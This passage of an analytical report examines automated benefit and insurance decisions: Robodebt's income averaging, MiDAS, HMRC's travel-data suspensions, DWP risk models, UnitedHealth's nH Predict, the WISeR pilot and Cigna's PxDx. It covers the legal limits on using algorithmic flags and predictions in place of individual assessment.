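Averaging gets her yearly total right, which may be why the method seemed plausible. But it understates her pay in the first half of the year and overstates it by the same amount in the second, and these errors don't cancel out because she claimed no benefit in the first half. The method works only for people with steady pay. If she had earned A$1,300 every fortnight, claimed benefit throughout and reported no income, averaging would have found a real debt. The mismatch alone didn't justify sending a bill, but it was a good reason to look for payslips,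 which would distinguish the two cases.

Murphy thought senior officials and ministers should have seen this, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. He also noted that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and at its peak the automated system started about that many investigations a week. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same averaging mistake, but at the old pace the clerk could also have telephoned the employer.

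#### The courts and the Royal Commission

By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears benefits appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government kept using it and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question. Only in November 2019, in the test case *Amato*, did it agree to a declaration that the debt was invalid. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, attributes the illegality to the use of averages instead of actual fortnightly income, a reversed burden of proof and the lack of any evidence that could prove the debts.

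Murphy's declaration, made in June 2021 with the government's consent, covers only debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's pay was likely to have been steady. According to the judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney reports the Royal Commission's count as 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, worth A$1.751 billion. The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds, and the settlement that Murphy approved added A$112 million, including legal costs.

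At that point, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission's July 2023 report made that explanation harder to believe. Justice Beach quoted its findings at length in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that, according to that department's advice, the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The wider package promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years.

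In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

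The Royal Commission's documents also led to the class action being reopened, this time with a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside the law. That claim never went to trial. The government settled, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved payments of up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. According to the broadcaster SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share up to A$475 million of this as compensation. People from whom the government collected an invalid debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or apply for an individual assessment, which may bring more. People who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's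 *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Besides averaging, Centrelink had for decades used a similar shortcut called "income apportionment". When a pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, this method spread the pay on the payslip evenly over the days in the period. University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reported that a court had ruled this method unlawful too, and that the government would have to recalculate more than A$4 billion of debts. The government responded with legislation to validate past use of the method. Apportionment starts from real payslips and usually misplaces a few days' pay, so its errors are typically much smaller than Robodebt's, but it still assumes when someone earned the money.

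### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a more serious accusation on similar evidence. In October 2013 it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that over two years the system accused more than 40,000 people of fraud with no human involvement.

A mismatch between the claimant's and employer's accounts of, for example, wages or why a job had ended was enough to start the process. For wages, the system could spread an employer's quarterly total evenly over the weeks, which is Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. It then sent a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. The questionnaire often went only to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because they had found work. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was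 entitled to benefits, with a set of ready-made answers to choose from. The system recorded fraud if no reply came, and could also do so based on the answers. Gilman describes the notices as designed to make people admit to fraud inadvertently.

MiDAS inferred claimants' intent from their failure to respond. This was worse than Robodebt's use of silence to infer income, because a missed deadline in 2014 is hardly evidence of what someone intended in 2012. It also cost people more. A claimant who had been overpaid $1,000 had to repay it, plus a 400% penalty of $4,000. Gilman reports that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

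Gilman reports that an audit found 93% of the accusations wrong, but that figure comes from an early review of part of the caseload. The agency's fuller review, published in 2017, found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed, but 44% is still a poor error rate for fraud findings. The reviews checked for fraud, so some of the people they cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake.

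In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss claims against state officials, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was already clear. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people whose money the agency had seized could sue the state for damages under the state constitution's due process clause. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, and a judge gave final approval in 2024.

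### Travel records and child benefit

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used border records in much the same way. Parents generally lose child benefit if they move abroad. HMRC matched its list of recipients against Home Office travel data to identify people who seemed to have left the UK and not returned. It then suspended payments to about 23,500 families.

The records showed departures much more reliably than returns. A family from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, come home through Dublin and drive across a border with no passport control, and the data would show only the outward flight. Other parents had booked flights they never took. HMRC stopped the money before it wrote to the families for proof that they still lived in the UK.

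HMRC could have caught many of these errors by checking its own files. During a pilot, it checked whether each parent was still on a British payroll, but it dropped that check when it extended the scheme nationwide. A payroll check can't prove where a parent lives, since some parents have no job and a few people keep a British job after moving away. But it costs almost nothing, so it should easily pass the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. After newspapers reported the suspensions, HMRC apologised, restored the check and gave families a month to reply before it stopped any payment. Thousands of these families had still been living in the country.

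### Why a flag is not proof

Even a much better system would produce mostly false alarms if few of the people it checks have done anything wrong. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 claimants through a model, and 1% of them are ineligible. If the model flags 90% of the ineligible people and 5% of the eligible ones, it will flag 900 people correctly and 4,950 by mistake.

- Of the 1,000 ineligible people, it flags 900.
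- Of the 99,000 eligible people, it flags 4,950.

That makes 5,850 flags, of which 900 are right, or about 15%. In general, if b is the share of claimants who are ineligible, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends heavily on b. If 10% of the claimants were ineligible, about two-thirds of the same model's flags would be correct. An agency therefore learns very little from a vendor's advertised "90% detection" about how likely a flagged claimant is to be ineligible.

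A flag in this example raises the chance that a person is ineligible from 1% to 15%, so an investigator who starts with the flagged files will find far more errors than one who picks files at random. But a 15% chance does not meet a standard of more likely than not.

Nor does an unanswered letter add much. Suppose that the agency writes to all 5,850 people, and that 60% of the ineligible and 40% of the eligible fail to reply. The agency now has 2,520 silent people, of whom 540 are ineligible. That is 21%, so if it treats silence as proof, nearly four in five of its findings will be wrong. Compare a check against a separate source, such as payroll records, that clears 80% of the eligible people and mistakenly clears 10% of the ineligible ones. This leaves 1,800 people, of whom 810, or 45%, are ineligible. The agency still has to investigate them, but it has stopped troubling almost 4,000 people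 who had done nothing wrong. (The gain would be smaller if the second source shared the first one's errors, as it would if both relied on the same employer's form.)

In Britain, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) check Universal Credit claims that they think are at risk of being wrong, under a programme called Targeted Case Review. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, a smaller share than DWP had expected. The incorrect claims presumably include honest mistakes as well as fraud. The programme still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, more than forecast. Reviews can therefore be worthwhile even when most of the claims checked are correct, provided that the agency does not treat a claim's selection for review as proof that it is wrong.

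### Choosing whom to investigate

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP was testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review, and that staff would make all the decisions. This raises the question of whether selection needs its own safeguards if a person properly examines the evidence afterwards.

An agency arguably doesn't have to justify each review in advance. Tax authorities have always chosen whom to audit, and nobody has a right to be left out. A review isn't a finding against the claimant, and an agency that had to justify each one would carry out very few. Better selection also means fewer people with correct claims are reviewed. To find 1,000 incorrect claims at a success rate of 20%, staff must review 5,000 files, 4,000 of which are in order. At 40%, they need to review only 2,500, of which 1,500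 are in order.

This argument works as long as selection leads only to a review. *Risky business*, Stevens's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, describes claimants whose benefit was suspended for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP told Parliament that 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. For someone whose rent is due, a suspension has much the same effect as a refusal. It is an adverse decision, and it needs evidence about her own claim as well as a risk score.

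Unequal selection can do harm even if every later decision is correct. Suppose two groups each have 50,000 claimants, of whom 1% are ineligible. A model detects 90% of the ineligible claimants in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of eligible claimants in the first group and 10% in the second. That is 2,475 people in the first group and 4,950 in the second. Everyone eligible may keep their money in the end, but twice as many eligible people in the second group have to find bank statements and other evidence. If detection rates also differ, the agency will catch more wrongdoing in the group it watches more closely. A later model trained on those cases may then overestimate that group's risk.

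DWP's earlier model, which scores requests for Universal Credit advances, shows how hard it is to judge such differences from outside. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and their outcomes for every protected characteristic the department analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, calls this consistent bias. But the model scores almost a million requests a year, and in a sample that size even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Groups may also differ in how often they make false claims. One would want to know how often each group's flagged requests turn out to be genuine, and how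 far apart those rates are.

In a later fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP weighed the statistics together with the scale of the fraud, the safeguards around the model and the delays it causes when judging whether the model was a reasonable and proportionate control. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff had rejected after a review. That is small compared with the £0.8 billion DWP paid out in advances in 2024–25 alone, although DWP credits its wider controls with preventing considerably more fraud.

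An MP asked in October 2026 how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply may well be accurate, since a member of staff is involved between the model's flag and any investigation, but it avoids the question about the stage at which the model has its effect. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, as saying that departments need to be upfront about these tools if they want public trust. Publishing a model's exact features could help fraudsters avoid it, but departments could publish how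 often its flags were right for each group without that risk.

Selecting a claim for review therefore seems to need safeguards, though lighter ones than refusing a claim does. The agency could keep paying during the review and hide the score from the reviewer, who might otherwise look for reasons to agree with it. It should also review some claims at random. If staff examine only flagged claims, the agency can't learn how many ineligible people the model misses or how common ineligibility is, and it needs both numbers for the calculation above. Random review does put some people through an inquiry for no reason particular to them, and Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of Universal Credit claimants to undergo a Targeted Case Review in the coming years. The random sample can be small, however.

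At least in Australia, courts may give little help to people who object only to how an agency selected them for an inquiry, if the inquiry finds good evidence. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action received nothing from the 2021 settlement, mostly because Centrelink had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements they sent in reply to its letters. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme tainted whatever it found. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court thought this argument weak because the income information was accurate. The 2026 settlement still excludes people whose debts were based on such information from the start.

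### Fraud scores and photographs in insurance

Private insurance divides the burden of proof in a similar way. The policyholder must show that they suffered a kind of loss the policy covers. An insurer that relies on an exclusion must generally prove that the exclusion applies. So when Helen Brandt claimed for her kitchen floor, her insurer had to prove that the leak had run for more than fourteen days, and it could not do so from the age of her house.

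State laws modelled on the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act require insurers to investigate reasonably before refusing a claim, and courts have worked out what this means mostly in lawsuits for bad faith. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), a roofer hurt his back in a fall. His policy paid for life after an accident but only briefly for an illness, and the insurer reclassified his injury as an illness without consulting his doctors or arranging an examination. The California Supreme Court held that an insurer must look fully into the facts that might support a claim, even after it has found evidence against the claim.

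Under this standard, an insurer can use a fraud score to refer a claim to an investigator, but not as a substitute for the investigation. The investigator needs facts about the particular loss, such as a receipt with the wrong date or a weather record that shows no storm. She also has to follow up any evidence that the claim is genuine. If the score is high because the policyholder bought the policy three weeks before the fire, the insurer should ask why she bought it then, and a completion date on a new house would be a good answer. Insurers have good reason to investigate, since honest customers pay for fraud through their premiums. But if an insurer holds a claim for months because of a score and finds nothing, it has made the policyholder wait for money it owed her.

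In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a proposed class action filed in Illinois in 2022, two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, allege that State Farm's claims-screening software puts Black policyholders through more checks and longer waits than white ones. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that Judge Virginia Kendall found a plausible link between the insurer's policy and the racial disparities in the plaintiffs' statistics. She dismissed some of their claims under the Fair Housing Act and let the rest proceed. Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that the case is now in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and that the focus is on State Farm's automated claims tools. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Discovery may matter more here than in most lawsuits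 because a policyholder who notices that her own claim is slow can't see how the software scored other people's claims.

Photo-based estimates raise a different problem because a camera records only surfaces. Suppose Brandt's pipe had burst that morning, so the policy covered the damage. She photographs the floor with her phone, and software prices the visible boards at $2,100. When a builder lifts them, the layer underneath is soaked, and the full repair costs $6,000. The insurer did nothing wrong by paying $2,100 quickly if it told her that the figure covered only what the photographs showed and that it would look again once the floor was up. If it offered the $2,100 as a final settlement, or refused the claim because the stain looked old in the picture, it would be drawing conclusions that the photographs can't support. A reasonable insurer would send someone to look whenever the answer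 depends on something the photographs can't show, which will be fairly often for water damage.

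## Applying the governing criteria to the individual

Once the facts are known, the decision-maker has to apply the test in the statute, regulations or insurance policy to the particular person. A court can overturn an official's decision if they used a different test or ignored a factor the statute required them to consider. Helen Brandt's insurer made this kind of mistake when it relied on her claim's resemblance to previously refused claims instead of the test in her policy.

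Predictions about similar people are often right, but they cannot replace the test because an individual may meet it when most similar people do not. Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, usually after a hospital stay, if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can practically get it only as an inpatient. A patient who still needs that care on day 30 meets the test, even if nearly everyone like her went home by day 18.

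Doctors also reason from similar patients. A surgeon who expects a fracture to heal in twelve weeks is relying on an average, and judging whether more therapy will help someone requires a prediction. So a statistical estimate is a sensible starting point on the day of admission, when nobody knows how the recovery will go. But by day 18, the therapist's notes from day 17 are much better evidence of what the patient needs. The estimate also leaves out anything that isn't among its inputs, such as an infection in the second week.

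### How nH Predict works

More than half of Medicare's members get their benefits from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. UnitedHealthcare is the largest of these insurers. In 2020 its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth, which uses a predictive model called nH Predict to help manage members' care after they leave hospital.

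According to a 2023 investigation by the news site STAT, the model's inputs include the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The model compares her with a database of about six million patients and estimates how many days of care she will need, which gives a target discharge date.

Even a prediction that is right on average would make a poor cut-off. Suppose a model predicts 20 days of care for each of 100 similar patients. Forty recover in 14 days, forty in 20 and twenty in 32, so the average is 20. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 20, the twenty slowest to recover each lose 12 days of care they need. Nothing offsets this, because the patients who recovered in 14 days have already gone home. Robodebt's income averaging had a similar flaw.

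The error can also grow. With the cut-off in place, the average stay falls to 17.6 days. If engineers retrain the model on these stays without marking which ones the insurer cut short, it will predict 17.6 days for the next hundred patients. A cut-off at 17.6 days would affect sixty people instead of twenty.

### What the families allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, recounts the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. In November 2023, Lokken's estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota, and more patients and families joined later. The plaintiffs want to represent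 everyone the insurer treated the same way.

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. They say the model set an expected end date for care, and staff then issued a notice that Medicare coverage would stop, whatever the patient's own doctors thought. They also allege, citing STAT, that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

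UnitedHealthcare denies this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that care staff use the tool to suggest services and help families plan (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The most damaging public evidence is probably a performance target. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the model projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could offset a long stay with a short one, but they would still have a reason to end care near the predicted date. Such a target would make the prediction a criterion in practice, even if a doctor signed every refusal.

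The best-known figure in the case, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is much weaker. It is the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed. The plaintiffs call it an error rate, as news reports and social media posts often do, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals might include hardly any mistakes or thousands of them.

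In an exhibit to Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers said they based both figures on STAT's reporting, three former naviHealth employees, a U.S. Senate investigation and conversations with more than 150 people who believed that naviHealth had refused their claims. The lawyers gave this explanation in September 2025 and said they had not yet been able to obtain evidence on the point from UnitedHealth.

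Using figures from the insurers, the majority staff of the investigating Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That rate covers requests for permission to begin care, while the lawsuit is mostly about when payment for it stopped. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase.

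### How a description became a promise

UnitedHealth's first defence was that federal law barred the families' lawsuit, which they had brought under state law. Congress has made federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state law on the same subject. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim agreed with UnitedHealth on most of the claims but let two go ahead, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies into contracts.

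These claims survived because of the wording of the plan documents. Every Medicare Advantage member receives an Evidence of Coverage, which explains what the plan covers and how it works. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealthcare's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made claim decisions, and didn't mention AI. The drafters may have meant only to describe how the department worked, but members bought the plan on those terms, so the families could argue that the insurer had promised them human decision-makers. The court can decide whether the insurer kept that promise by comparing its conduct with its own documents, without enforcing any state standard for Medicare.

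Patients normally have to complete Medicare's internal appeals before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Judge Tunheim waived this requirement because he found that they had suffered irreparable injury and that further appeals would be futile. He has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke the promise, since at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

This kind of lawsuit has the unusual advantage that patients don't have to show the algorithm was inaccurate, because even a perfect algorithm would break a promise that physicians would decide. But the insurer wrote that promise and can change it next year. The insurer may also be able to keep it with very little physician review. Cigna faces a separate lawsuit over PxDx, a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, and those claims did technically go through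 a doctor.

The same reasoning has shaped what evidence the plaintiffs can see. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with a single question, whether it had used nH Predict in place of medical directors for the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over much more. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), it had to produce:

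- policies and training materials for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it began using nH Predict;
- documents on how the model works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to supplant physicians;
- any savings on post-acute care that it projected when it bought naviHealth;
- performance reviews and pay records for the medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations;
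- records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the model;
- the names of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

Elkins did not order the company to produce the model's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This makes sense if the question is who decided, but the case may end without anyone outside the company learning how good the predictions were. She also deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations at all. UnitedHealth had objected that naming everyone involved in decisions to end coverage, both medical directors and care coordinators, would mean naming thousands of people. This suggests that the medical directors don't work alone, though it isn't an admission that coordinators decide anything.

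*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the company got an extension to 29 April to deliver the documents. The parties have since argued mainly about money. The plaintiffs' main theory is that members overpaid, because a plan with the promised review is worth more than one without it. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs reply that they accept the price but object to not getting what they paid for. On 1 September, Elkins allowed the company to add this defence, and the *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October. The court has not yet ruled on whether the defence succeeds.

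Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used nH Predict and faces a similar proposed class action, which patients filed in Kentucky in December 2023. A win for the families in Minnesota wouldn't settle that case, because any promise Humana made would have to be in its own plan documents.

### The federal rule on individual assessment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has dealt with the problem more directly. Its April 2023 rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Insurers may write their own only where Medicare's are not fully established, and must publish those criteria with the supporting evidence. An insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary must consider the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another health professional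 with relevant expertise must review the case before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

In February 2024, CMS sent insurers guidance on how the rule applied to algorithms, with an example very close to the facts alleged in *Lokken*. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her care based on that prediction alone. It must reassess her condition before sending the termination notice, and it may stop coverage only if she no longer meets the criteria at that time.

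CMS didn't specify how thorough the reassessment must be, or how much weight a prediction may carry alongside the clinical notes. An insurer that cites the prediction and one line from a nurse's note could therefore argue that it hasn't relied on the prediction alone. An auditor could test whether staff really reassess each patient by comparing the dates on which coverage ended with the dates the model predicted. If they do, the end dates should vary about as much as recoveries do. If most fall within a day of the prediction, the reassessment probably isn't changing many decisions.

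In November 2024, CMS proposed to define automated systems and to require insurers to provide care equitably when they use them. It left those provisions out of the final rule in April 2025.

The 2023 rule first applied to coverage in January 2024, too late for Gene Lokken, although Medicare Advantage insurers already had to cover what traditional Medicare covers. The rule is also of limited use to patients in court, because CMS enforces it and because federal standards displace more state law the more thoroughly they cover a subject. State laws such as California's Physicians Make Decisions Act may therefore do little to help Medicare Advantage members.

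### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. A private company carries out the reviews in each state, and CMS encourages it to use AI.

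The companies have to apply Medicare's existing criteria, so on paper WISeR avoids the main problem with nH Predict. The concern is how CMS pays them. Using the terms in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the fee for a refused request is

B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q

where B is the average amount that Medicare spends when it pays for the service in that area, D is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, and Q is a quality multiplier of 90%, 95% or 100%. If B is $1,000 and D is 10%, a company with a top quality score earns $225 for the refusal. It earns nothing for an approval.

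The quality multiplier penalizes low scores only mildly. A company with 1,000 such refusals would earn $225,000 with the best score and $202,500 with the worst, and it could make up the difference with 112 more refusals. However, CMS has stronger tools. It audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

The guide and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* set out further safeguards:

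- A licensed clinician must review every request before the company refuses it.
- The company should normally decide within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient.
- A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The company bears the cost of these reviews and earns at most one fee per patient for a given service.
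- The company loses its fee if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal.
- Doctors with at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90% can skip the process. Companies may lower that threshold, and the one in Washington State uses 80%, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*.

The required clinical review resembles the compromise suggested earlier for welfare offices, in which software could approve claims but only people could refuse them. The financial safeguards depend on someone contesting a refusal. If the doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its fee even if the patient met every criterion. Appealing is also risky, because a provider must first perform the service and submit a claim, as DLA Piper (2026) pointed out.

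Courts have long distrusted decision-makers who profit from one result. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a mayor who received a fee only when he found defendants guilty. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), it allowed private insurers' employees to hear Medicare disputes, partly because they had no financial stake in the outcome. WISeR's companies do have a financial stake. The government could answer that these companies make only the first decision and that later appeals go to people who gain nothing from a refusal. It could also argue that a flat fee per review would give companies little reason to look hard for waste. Both points are fair, but CMS could have avoided most of the problem by paying for accuracy, as measured by its own audits.

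The pilot started badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all, and CMS told the Washington company that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

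The digital-rights group EFF obtained the letters by suing CMS. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for EFF, Cohen (2026) concludes from an earlier batch of records that WISeR has caused widespread delays and denials of care, and cites reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

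In November, researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota reported the first measurements of the pilot's effect. They compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. In the pilot's first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. This pattern is consistent with a backlog that delayed treatment, though doctors may also have learned how to get requests approved.

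The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS could partly answer this by having independent clinicians compare a random sample of refused requests with the coverage criteria. That would miss patients whose doctors stopped asking for approval, so reviewers would also need to check the records of patients with similar conditions whose doctors made no request.

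## When human review counts as a real decision

Under WISeR, a clinician must review each request before the company refuses it. Many rules on automated decisions require something similar, but a clinician can review a request by studying the patient's records or by clicking a button. Claimants need meaningful human review, by a person with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different decision. There is a long-running dispute over whether doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, gave patients anything like this under a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

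### How PxDx refuses a claim

In 2023 the news site ProPublica investigated PxDx together with The Capitol Forum, using internal records and interviews with former staff. They described a process with few steps:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it accepts each one.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor sends in a claim with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
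3. If the two codes match the list, the software approves the claim.
4. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for refusal as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna.
5. The medical director signs the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that fifty took ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

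The savings depended on speed. A nurse and a medical director reviewed an ordinary refusal, which could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a doctor had read each file at the usual cost, Cigna would have lost money on most of these refusals.

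Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment by approving correctly coded claims, and that the review never denies anyone care because it happens after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill if the claim is denied. Cigna's lawyers wrote in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give a different one.

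The lawyers also quoted ProPublica's article as saying that PxDx simply let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. ProPublica was reporting the view of Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's development. Muney also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the PxDx claims.

Even by Cigna's account, the medical director apparently decides from the claim form, not the patient's records. This is adequate when the form settles the matter, for instance when a doctor has billed for a test that no policy covers, but not when the records show a condition on Cigna's list that the doctor left off the form.

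### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors had decided, because doctors were the ones using PxDx. The families suing UnitedHealth similarly rely on a promise of physician review.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that even if Cigna had wide discretion to interpret the plans, it couldn't read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same conclusion about a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse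 care as medically unnecessary. He added that, at 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm. He had to assume the patients' allegations were true, and no court has yet ruled on what the medical directors actually did.

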